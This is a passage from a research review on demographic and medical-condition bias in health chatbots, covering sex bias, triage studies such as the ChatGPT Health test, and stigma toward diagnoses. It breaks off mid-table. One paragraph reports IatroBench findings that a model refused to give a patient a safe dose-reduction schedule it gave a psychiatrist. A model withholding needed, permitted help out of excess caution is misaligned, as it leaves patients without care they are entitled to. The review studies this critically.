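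GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman in four of the 11 notes. Krieger and colleagues call this misdiagnosis, but that is too strong for at least one of the notes, a case of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Although anxiety ranked 6.5 for the woman and 8.1 for the man in that case, the correct diagnosis ranked close to first for both.

Results from Chinese models give further reason to doubt that a tester can infer which patients a model will misdiagnose from the patients it invents. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that 79.2% of the high blood pressure patients generated by Baidu's Ernie were men, compared with 42.4% in national data. When Ernie and two other Chinese models diagnosed the same 19 teaching cases, changing the patient's sex altered the rank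 of the correct diagnosis in eight of them, but neither sex was at a consistent disadvantage.

### Guessing a patient's sex

A model may also assume a patient's sex when the prompt omits it. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes in which sex should not affect the initial diagnostic steps. They removed every reference to the patient's sex and told four models to answer "male" or "female". In a second experiment, the models could also abstain.

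| Model | Answered "female" when it had to choose | Abstained when it could |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

When they had to choose, all four models answered "female" every time for psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" every time for cardiology and urology. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that base rates can't explain this. Depression and anxiety affect 1.5 to 2 women for every man, so a model that matched those rates would sometimes have answered "male" for psychiatry.

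This argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who must make a single guess, and who knows that 60% of such patients are women, will be right most often by always answering "female". The specialty results also come from very few cases. The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so at least 38 specialties had only one vignette, and "100%" can mean ten identical answers about one patient.

The high abstention rates suggest that much of the skew came from forcing the models to guess. But DeepSeek still guessed in 42% of its answers, and most chatbot users do not think to tell the model that it may decline to guess. An assumption about sex can go unnoticed, as when GPT-3.5 answered the sexual-health questions that Levy and colleagues collected as though a young woman had asked them.

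In a third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues told models the patient's sex and asked for five likely diagnoses. In 58% to 78% of male-female pairs, depending on the model, the man's list contained at least one diagnosis that the woman's did not. The researchers conclude that hidden associations with sex persist even in models that decline to guess a patient's sex. But they did not compare two lists for the same man, so it is unknown how often the lists would differ by chance. Random variation probably contributed, because the lists became less alike at higher temperatures. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap fell from 76% at temperature 0.2 to 50% at 1.0.

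### Chatbots with an assigned gender

Developers sometimes give the chatbot itself a gender, for example by telling it to act as a female doctor. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested the Chinese models) gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model answered as a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor of unspecified gender.

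The diagnosis was consistent across the three roles in 91% to 97% of cases. This measure is generous because it counts three different wrong answers as consistent. The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer in all three roles in only 59% of cases, and it judged the patient's gender relevant more often when playing a male doctor than a female one. GPT-4.1 was consistent in more than 90% of cases.

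Llama's judgements were also inconsistent. For infectious diseases, with no gender assigned, it rated the patient's gender relevant in 40% of cases but necessary in 60%, although anything necessary to a diagnosis must also be relevant. The study shows that a role can change how a model reasons about gender, but it did not test whether this led to different care for male and female patients.

### Summaries of care records

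Summaries have a more direct effect on care because staff may read them in place of the full record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used real notes on 617 older people from a London local authority, which decides how much home help and other care each person gets. He excluded notes that would not make sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and made a male and a female version of each remaining note. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Two were open-weight models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and the other two were older.

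Gemma's summaries understated women's needs compared with men's. They used about 5% more physical-health terms for men than for women (15,065 and 14,391) and 8% more mental-health terms. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The counts for "unable" were 373 and 276, and those for "disabled" were 18 and 1.

In one pair of summaries, the man's version said he had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 while in hospital after a fall, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another pair described an 84-year-old man as having "no care package and poor mobility", but the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The differences came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries, as Gemma rarely invented diagnoses for the men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions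 across all four models.

Two programs that score the tone of a text both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. A more positive summary is a disadvantage when a local authority allocates care by need, so the higher scores are not necessarily a sign of favouritism towards women. The two programs' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09), so the word counts are better evidence.

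Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in tone, themes or individual words. Llama 3 and Gemma were similar in size and summarised the same notes, so using a language model does not inevitably produce this bias. Rickman did not test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading Gemma's summaries. Care managers also meet the people they assess, which could correct some of the omissions.

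Other evidence on wording is also mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, but some of these examined recommendation letters or descriptions of images. The study of Chinese models cites earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found no significant racial bias in texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for HIV patients.

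### The wording of advice

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B writes equally readable answers for patients from different demographic groups. The study created 84 patient profiles by combining four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups. The model answered 500 medical questions for each profile, giving 42,000 answers.

The researchers measured readability with the Flesch reading ease score:

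score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means easier text, and plain English scores about 60 to 70. Answers averaged 5.9 for men, 4.8 for women and −3.5 for intersex people. Among ethnic groups, American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the hardest text in every medical category, scoring −8.7 for mental-health advice. Answers for them, for Pacific Islanders and for Black patients were also the longest.

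By this measure, the answers were extremely hard to read for every group. The true difficulty may be lower, because the formula can count a bulleted list without full stops as one very long sentence. Some of the gap between groups could also come from answers repeating a long label such as "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander", which adds syllables without making the medical advice harder to follow.

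Longer advice may even be better. Being intersex can affect a person's anatomy or hormone treatment, and a good answer to some questions would discuss this. It is harder to see why an American Indian patient should get denser text about anxiety. The scores alone can't show whether the longer answers contained more useful information or only more words. Kondrup and Imouza describe their study as exploratory and plan to examine what the answers recommend.

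## Medical-condition bias: unequal caution across illnesses

The correct advice usually differs between illnesses, so testing for medical-condition bias first requires a rule for when two illnesses deserve the same caution. The best-known evidence comes from a January 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health told every stroke patient to go to the emergency department but usually told a patient with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within a day or two.

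### Equal harm, equal urgency

A reasonable rule is that equal expected harm from waiting calls for equal urgency. Expected harm is the chance that waiting will hurt the patient, multiplied by how bad the result would be. Suppose a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and an unneeded hospital visit costs 1 unit, counting the bill, the lost time and the delay to other patients. If the chance of an emergency is p, waiting has an expected cost of 100p and going has an expected cost of 1 − p. Going is better when

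100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101.

The threshold is therefore a risk of about 1%. A patient with a 3% risk should go, and one with a 0.3% risk can wait.

For another illness, a missed emergency might do only 50 units of harm, which puts the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%. A patient with a 4% risk of this emergency and a patient with a 2% risk of the 100-unit one both face 2 units of expected harm, and both are at about twice their threshold. A chatbot that regularly sent only one of them to hospital would show medical-condition bias, unless the visit were riskier for the other. This could happen if the other patient had a weak immune system and the waiting room was crowded.

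The rule concerns the harm from waiting, which can differ from how serious the disease is. A changing mole may be a deadly cancer, but seeing a doctor in two weeks rather than today usually makes little difference. A severe allergic reaction is very treatable but can kill within an hour.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, define the cost ratio, R, as the harm of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unneeded visit. A visit should be recommended when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + R). They argue that no ratio is correct for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones. The equal-harm rule allows any level of caution, as long as a chatbot weighs a unit of harm the same way whatever the illness.

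### Telling bias from ordinary error

A chatbot is biased against asthma patients if its errors across many of them tend in one direction, either too cautious or not cautious enough, and do so more than its errors about equally dangerous illnesses. A chatbot that is just bad at judging asthma will make both kinds of error. One wrong answer can't show which problem a chatbot has, so a tester needs many patients with each illness. Running one vignette a hundred times shows only how consistently the chatbot answers that vignette.

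A chatbot can also be dangerous when it is equally cautious about every illness. If it recommends the emergency department only when the risk is above 50%, it will miss emergencies of every kind. It will miss more of those with uncertain early signs, so it can seem biased against particular illnesses even though it applies the same threshold to all of them.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health two to four days after its launch on 7 January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within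 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level from published guidelines, and for half of the scenarios they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which gave 960 replies. The variants combined two options for each of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and an obstacle to getting care. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged each emergency.

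| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma patient, a 36-year-old, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had got only partial relief from using a rescue inhaler four times. Tests showed a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. People who are breathing hard normally have a low level, so a raised one suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health sometimes identified this as a warning sign, but then offered reassurance because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

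Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health made all five errors when the prompt included laboratory results. It identified the condition as early or mild but treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

ChatGPT Health made the opposite error with minor complaints. The physicians thought a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids, could safely monitor it at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 replies. It also sent a patient with Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face, to the emergency department in 22 of 32 replies. That advice is easier to defend, because a drooping face can also be a sign of stroke.

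The error about rectal bleeding was probably mild. Yamin and colleagues calculate that ChatGPT Health sent about 10% of non-emergency cases to the emergency department, and nearly all of those sent needed to see a doctor fairly soon. ChatGPT Health must therefore have told most of the patients with rectal bleeding to see a doctor within days or weeks, which is far less harmful than sending an asthma patient home to wait.

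Missing information explains some of the extra caution. When the correct advice was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 61 of 64 replies based on symptoms alone, but in only 22 of 64 when it had test results.

### Why 52% is not the rate of missed emergencies

Ramaswamy and colleagues' headline result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies). All 64 replies came from the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the researchers collected 128 replies to four textbook emergencies on 27 January, possibly from an updated version of the product. Including these replies lowers the rate to 17% (33 of 192).

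Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. For example, adding ten more textbook emergencies that the chatbot handled correctly would lower the rate to about 6%.

The test was also smaller than its 960 cases suggest, because each vignette had 16 variants and, as the reviewer noted, most of the variations hardly affected the answers. Missing 28 of 32 is far too consistent to be random variation, but it concerns one invented patient. ChatGPT Health might do better, or just as badly, with a different asthma patient.

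*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice to patients, found especially high over-triage in respiratory and infectious cases, so chatbots don't seem to take lung disease too lightly in general. The counts for some specialties were small, so this is only a rough guide.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a tendency to choose middle urgency levels, which would make emergencies seem less urgent and minor complaints more urgent. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since no answer can be too urgent for an emergency or too relaxed for a patient who should stay at home. This tendency can't explain the perfect results for the textbook emergencies. The contrast between those and the asthma attack is the study's best evidence of medical-condition bias, because all of these patients needed to go to hospital immediately.

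### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven patients who had suicidal thoughts, using the same two versions and 16 variants for each. The banner appeared with 41 of 224 replies.

Whether the banner appeared had little to do with how much danger the patient was in. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, it appeared every time the prompt described only symptoms, but never when the prompt also included normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk. It never appeared for two other patients with a method in mind, yet it appeared in 23 of 32 replies for a patient without one.

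The alert banners for suicidal patients were erratic, a weaker claim than senior author Girish Nadkarni's description of them as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The banner appeared with 17% of replies to patients who had a method in mind and 24% of replies to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, a single patient accounted for all of the banners. The rate was lowest, at 6%, for the patient at the lowest risk, who had passive thoughts such as wishing not to wake up. These counts cover only the banner, so a reply without one could still have advised the patient to seek help.

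### Race and sex in the same test

In cases that needed a doctor within two days, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 replies and the other patients in 16 of 112. The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16. Neither difference was significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing Black patients with the others ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so their odds of under-triage could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in their response to the peer reviewers that this result does not demonstrate equity.

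The prompts also never described anyone as white, so the test compared patients whose race was stated, such as "a Black man", with patients whose race was not, such as "a man". If it had found a difference, there would have been no way to tell whether the cause was the patient being Black or the mere mention of race.

Remarks from family or friends had a clearer effect. In scenarios with two acceptable levels of urgency, the answer differed from the usual one in 32 of 240 replies with such a remark and 8 of 240 without. But only 21 of those 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the remarks did not consistently make ChatGPT Health less cautious.

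### The dispute over the answer format

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to rate urgency by choosing a single letter, without asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that results from such a test depend heavily on its format.

The first experiment tested five models on the researchers' own asthma case. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in 100% when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance, but the October 2026 version withdraws that as a general claim because a second experiment suggested the opposite.

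The second experiment used the original 60 vignettes and six models. The table shows how many replies recommended the emergency department for the original asthma and ketoacidosis patients. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and a range in the table means they disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient's own style, free-text answer | Patient's own style, one-letter answer |
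|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Overall under-triage | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text answers had the worst score but were less dangerous than it suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the graders often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two of the answers on the symptom-only cases judged them safe, and also disagreed that the asthma patient needed emergency care. This was one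 clinician's opinion against that of three physicians working from guidelines, but it shows that the correct answer was open to dispute.

The experiment does not rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. Given the original prompt, their six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 replies. The six models received only one of the 16 variants, but the answer format was the same, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's failure.

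Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered a similar objection during peer review. They said fixed choices make scoring reproducible, and that real users would probably fare worse because their messages are less clear and complete than the vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results only partly support this prediction. Across all 60 vignettes, rewriting the prompt in a patient's style raised accuracy from 82% to 84% when the model answered with a letter, but lowered it to 79% when the model answered freely. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product.

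Neither experiment allowed a conversation. About 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question, and 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. A better test would supply the patient's answers and then score the final recommendation.

### Poor judgement or too little caution

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it underestimates the risk or because it requires too high a risk before recommending emergency care. Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate prompt, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers gives the relative weighting of missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency referrals that best fits a model's behaviour.

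The models ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. They included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unneeded visit, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 17% or 9% for referring a patient. The share of emergencies it caught was roughly 50% higher than ChatGPT Health's, with no increase in unneeded referrals.

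Too little caution therefore seems to explain much of the under-triage. *AcuityBench* (2026) is consistent with this, since GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate of the models it compared but missed more urgent cases. However, the explanation is incomplete. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than could be caught using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate, and Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the product's hidden instructions. The emergencies in their main analysis were also the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

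Yamin and colleagues estimated one cost ratio for each model across all illnesses. Estimating a separate ratio for each illness would test for medical-condition bias more directly. Suppose a model recommended emergency care at a 5% risk of stroke but only at a 40% risk of an asthma attack. If the harm from waiting were the same, the difference would be hard to justify.

### The same cases in OpenEvidence

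In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians. It under-triaged the patient in 8 of the 64 emergency replies (12.5%), compared with 33 for ChatGPT Health. All eight errors occurred when the prompt gave only symptoms.

OpenEvidence gave overly urgent advice in 68% of cases that patients could have monitored at home, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health. It also declined to choose an urgency level in 65 replies, all of them about non-urgent cases without test results. Declining may be sensible when a doctor can gather more information, but it would be less helpful to a patient using the tool alone.

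The emergencies were the same, so the gap between 12.5% and 52% reflects a difference between the products, not an inherent inability of language models to handle asthma and ketoacidosis. But the comparison covers only two emergency scenarios, so it can't establish that OpenEvidence is more consistent across illnesses in general.

### Psychiatric emergencies in 15 chatbots

Psychiatric cases make a useful comparison because laboratory results rarely determine how urgent they are. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 vignettes with the help of GPT-5.4. The vignettes covered 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a type of risk, each at four levels of urgency.

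The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Across all cases, 763 of 786 errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots did worst when a patient needed an assessment within a week, choosing a more urgent level 80% of the time. The general pattern held when the researchers removed the triage instructions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, so the answer format mattered less here than in the asthma case.

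The chatbots most often missed an emergency in a patient who had severe panic, had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of emergency care, and they tended to justify this by noting that the patient had no suicide plan or psychosis. Five missed a patient with dementia and sudden severe confusion who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. In both cases, as with the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences, the chatbots seem to have given more weight to the absence of a well-known danger sign than to clear evidence of decline.

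Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors. The models that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases the most. As in the work of Yamin and colleagues, the models ranked cases well and differed mainly in their thresholds. Adjusting each model's labels by a fixed rule raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% on reworded versions of the same cases and did not increase the number of missed emergencies.

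The under-triage rates of 5.5% for the psychiatric vignettes and 52% for ChatGPT Health do not establish that chatbots are more cautious about mental illness than physical illness. The studies used different products and vignettes, and neither matched psychiatric and physical cases by expected harm. The correct answers for the psychiatric vignettes were also uncertain. Two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time, and under-triage rose to 8.1% when the researchers used the clinicians' consensus as the standard.

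### What could make caution uneven

One possible cause is that textbook emergencies are common in the training text. Exam questions, first-aid guides and public campaigns repeatedly link a drooping face or a swollen throat with an emergency call, so a model learns the connection well. A peer reviewer of the ChatGPT Health test suggested that the training data contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency, and Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation without examining any training data. ChatGPT Health handled the textbook emergencies perfectly, so the explanation fits the results only if the scarce cases are slowly developing emergencies.

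Slowly worsening illnesses also require more inference. To recognise the asthma attack as an emergency, a model has to combine the repeated inhaler use, the weak breathing and the carbon dioxide level, and predict what they will lead to. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested this ability at five points in conversations between nurses and patients. Information given after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' triage. This supports the explanation, but the study did not compare gradual emergencies with sudden ones.

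A model may also encode a case's urgency internally but lose that information when it answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open-weight models. A simple statistical classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using the activity on the case description, whether the prompt asked for a letter choice or free text. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. Requiring a letter lowered accuracy in the smallest model but raised it in one of the others.

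Safety tuning may make models more cautious on particular topics. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave models matched cases, each written both as a patient's question and as a doctor's request for advice. In one case, the patient was about to run out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus gave the psychiatrist a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies but refused to give the patient one in all five, though it still warned about the danger of stopping. Across five models, patients were 13.1 percentage points less likely than doctors to get the elements of good advice that conflict with safety training. There was no significant gap for other elements.

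One would expect this pattern if safety tuning targeted particular topics, but the test has weaknesses. Gringras chose cases likely to trigger caution, the two versions differed in more than the user's profession, and Claude Opus graded the answers for this result, including its own. He also found no sign that models with more safety training had larger gaps, though five models are too few to rule this out. As with demographic bias, comparing one model before and after tuning would be more convincing, provided the illnesses were matched for expected harm.

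Experiments have directly tested the effects of the answer format and the threshold. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention training text and safety tuning as possible reasons for the excess urgency in psychiatric cases, but these explanations remain largely conjecture. Stigma attached to a diagnosis could also change how cautiously a chatbot responds, even when the patient's symptoms are physical.

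## Medical-condition bias: stigmatised diagnoses

A diagnosis can work like a social identity. Some people associate schizophrenia with violence, HIV with recklessness and cirrhosis with heavy drinking, and they treat anyone with the diagnosis accordingly. This can change the care a patient gets for an unrelated complaint. A man with schizophrenia and appendicitis may wait longer for treatment because the doctor suspects he is imagining the pain. Clinicians call this error diagnostic overshadowing.

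A language model that reads his record could make the same error, which would be medical-condition bias. In one respect, this is easier to test than unequal caution about asthma and stroke. The tester can keep the stomach pain the same in both versions of a vignette and change only the diagnosis in the patient's history, just as a counterfactual pair changes only race or sex. Under the equal-harm standard, both patients should get equally urgent advice unless the diagnosis changes how much harm waiting is likely to cause.

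### When a past diagnosis is relevant

Doctors ask about medical history because it often changes the right advice, so a tester can't treat every difference in a model's advice as prejudice. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, occasionally destroys so many white blood cells that a minor infection can become deadly, so a patient who takes it and develops a fever and sore throat needs an urgent blood test. A person with untreated HIV and a bad headache may have a brain infection that is rare in other people. Someone with cirrhosis should usually avoid ibuprofen, and someone who takes methadone for opioid addiction may need more than the usual dose of painkiller for a broken leg.

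In each of these cases, a doctor can explain how the diagnosis changes the risk or the treatment, and the diagnosis justifies a different response only as far as that explanation applies. If drugs have kept a patient's HIV under control for years, most of the extra risk of a brain infection is gone. Taking clozapine is no reason to treat a sprained wrist differently. These cases call for more care or different care, so they don't justify a model taking the patient less seriously.

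Panic disorder is harder to judge because panic attacks can cause chest pain, so a patient who has them is more likely than others to have chest pain without heart disease. Suppose 6% of patients with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, and a history of panic attacks lowers the figure to 3%. Both risks are well above the 1% threshold in the earlier example of equal harm, so patients with or without that history should go to hospital. The history could justify different advice only if the two risks were on opposite sides of the threshold, as 1.6% and 0.8% are.

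### Stigma on questionnaires

Some researchers have tested chatbots for stigma using questions like those long used to measure it in people. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues showed chatbots descriptions of people with mental-health conditions and asked questions such as how willing the chatbot would be to work closely with the person and how likely the person was to be violent towards others. The chatbots showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Moore warns that such stigma may lead patients to abandon mental-health care they need.

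The question about violence has a factual answer, so a higher rating for one condition could reflect a real difference in risk, an exaggerated one or a pure stereotype. A tester would need the true rates of violence to know which. The question about working together is about attitude, but a chatbot has no colleagues, so its answer mainly reveals which associations it learned in training. Neither question asks for medical advice, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a chatbot would advise a person with schizophrenia who had a broken wrist.

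Bucci (2026), in *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA*, reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Health* in which Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou gave six models standard stigma scales. The models' answers were less stigmatising than those of a benchmark of 56,612 people. One statement the models evaluated was that a lack of self-discipline causes mental illness.

This result is compatible with Moore and colleagues' because a model can be less prejudiced than people about every condition and still be more prejudiced about schizophrenia than about depression. Bucci and *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* both note that safety training is good at suppressing overt stereotypes, so low scores may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in other tasks.

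Researchers can also look for stigma in the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, searched these steps for stigmatising language about people with psychological conditions, and argue that multiple-choice questions miss the stigma there. Such language matters if a patient or clinician reads it, though it may not have influenced the final answer.

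### Stories about people with an illness

Wang and colleagues also tested the six models without asking about stigma directly. They wrote 51 short scenarios, in English and Chinese, and changed only what each said about a character's health. In one, described in SafetyNews New Zealand's *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026), Nick seems an ideal applicant for a spare room in a shared flat, and he mentions something about his health. The model has to continue the story after the flatmates have discussed him in private. Other scenarios concerned a place on a work project, an award for a student with excellent grades, and a road trip with friends.

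The models produced 61,200 decisions, an average of 200 per scenario for each model. Characters with HIV, hepatitis B or a mental illness fared systematically worse than healthy ones. Overall, the models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition than about a healthy one. The 399 people who completed the same scenarios were up to 23 times more likely to do so.

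A ratio of 13 does not show how common the negative stories were. The flatmates could have turned Nick away in 1% of stories when he was healthy and 13% when he was ill, or in 5% and 65%. A model with the second pair of rates would portray far more hostility to sick people.

The health information was irrelevant to most of these decisions, which is a strength of the design. HIV does not spread through sharing a flat, and hepatitis B is no reason to deny a good student an award. But a story can portray prejudice without endorsing it. A model that continues Nick's story is partly predicting what flatmates would do, and some real flatmates would reject him. The human results suggest that a story in which everyone welcomed him equally might be less realistic. The study shows that the models associate these illnesses with rejection, and that good questionnaire scores do not rule this out.

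The kind of negative story also depended on the illness. According to Bucci, the models more often linked HIV and psychiatric conditions to danger or social distance, and tended to portray people with back pain or high blood pressure as pitiable or less competent. A model that associates a patient with danger might add a needless warning to a summary for staff, and one that associates him with incompetence might leave out a treatment that requires him to measure his own doses.

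None of the scenarios asked for health advice, so the study did not test for either error. A closer test would add HIV to the record of a patient with a sprained ankle and compare the summaries or replies a model drafts. Each scenario was also a single prompt. Wang and her colleagues plan to examine whether longer conversations would make the bias accumulate or correct it.

### Sickle cell disease

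Sickle cell disease is the hardest case because it is closely associated with race. It makes red blood cells stiff and crescent-shaped, so they block small blood vessels and cause attacks of severe pain called pain crises. Many patients need strong opioids during a crisis, and no blood test or scan can measure their pain. A patient who has had dozens of crises may know which drug and dose will work, and a suspicious doctor may take this as a sign of addiction. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links racial bias and unfounded suspicions of "drug-seeking" to severe undertreatment of these patients' pain.

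In the United States, nearly all people with sickle cell disease are Black. If a model recommended too little pain relief for them, the cause could be racial bias, stigma attached to the illness, or both. Comparing a Black patient who has sickle cell disease with a white patient who has a kidney stone would not separate these explanations, because the patients differ in both race and illness.

A better test would use all four combinations of race and illness. The white patient with sickle cell disease could be of Greek descent, with a blood test in the record that confirms the diagnosis. Suppose a model offered a strong opioid in these shares of cases:

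| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney stone | 80% | 78% |
| Sickle cell disease | 72% | 60% |

The racial gap is 2 percentage points for kidney stones and 12 for sickle cell disease. The gap between the illnesses is 8 points for white patients and 18 for Black patients. If the effects of race and illness simply added together, the racial gap would be the same for both illnesses. The extra 10 points therefore arise only when a patient is Black and has sickle cell disease. A tester who varied race only in patients with kidney stones would have found only the 2-point gap.

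The four patients would also need to have the same level of pain and the same history of opioid use. Someone who takes opioids every day usually needs a higher dose for the same relief, so matching patients only on pain could hide undertreatment. If a patient with sickle cell disease who took opioids every day got the same dose as a kidney-stone patient who had never taken one, the model would look fair, but the dose might be far too small.

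Huang and colleagues made every sickle cell patient in their vignettes Black, to match the American population, and varied the patients' age, sex and sexual orientation. Their experiment so can't separate the effect of race from that of illness, but it shows how the wording of a medical note can affect a model's decision about pain relief.

### Stigmatising language in medical notes

Stigmatising language is wording in a medical note that doubts, blames or disparages the patient. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant", "drug addict" and "poor historian" as examples. It explains that clinicians can copy such terms from one record to the next, where other staff may read them as objective facts. The record of a patient with a stigmatised illness can therefore bias its readers against the patient, and those readers may now include language models.

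Huang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain but has no confirming blood test or scan). For each illness, clinical experts wrote a neutral note and 21 stigmatising changes to it, seven each of doubt, blame and maligning language. These examples come from the sickle cell note:

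| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|
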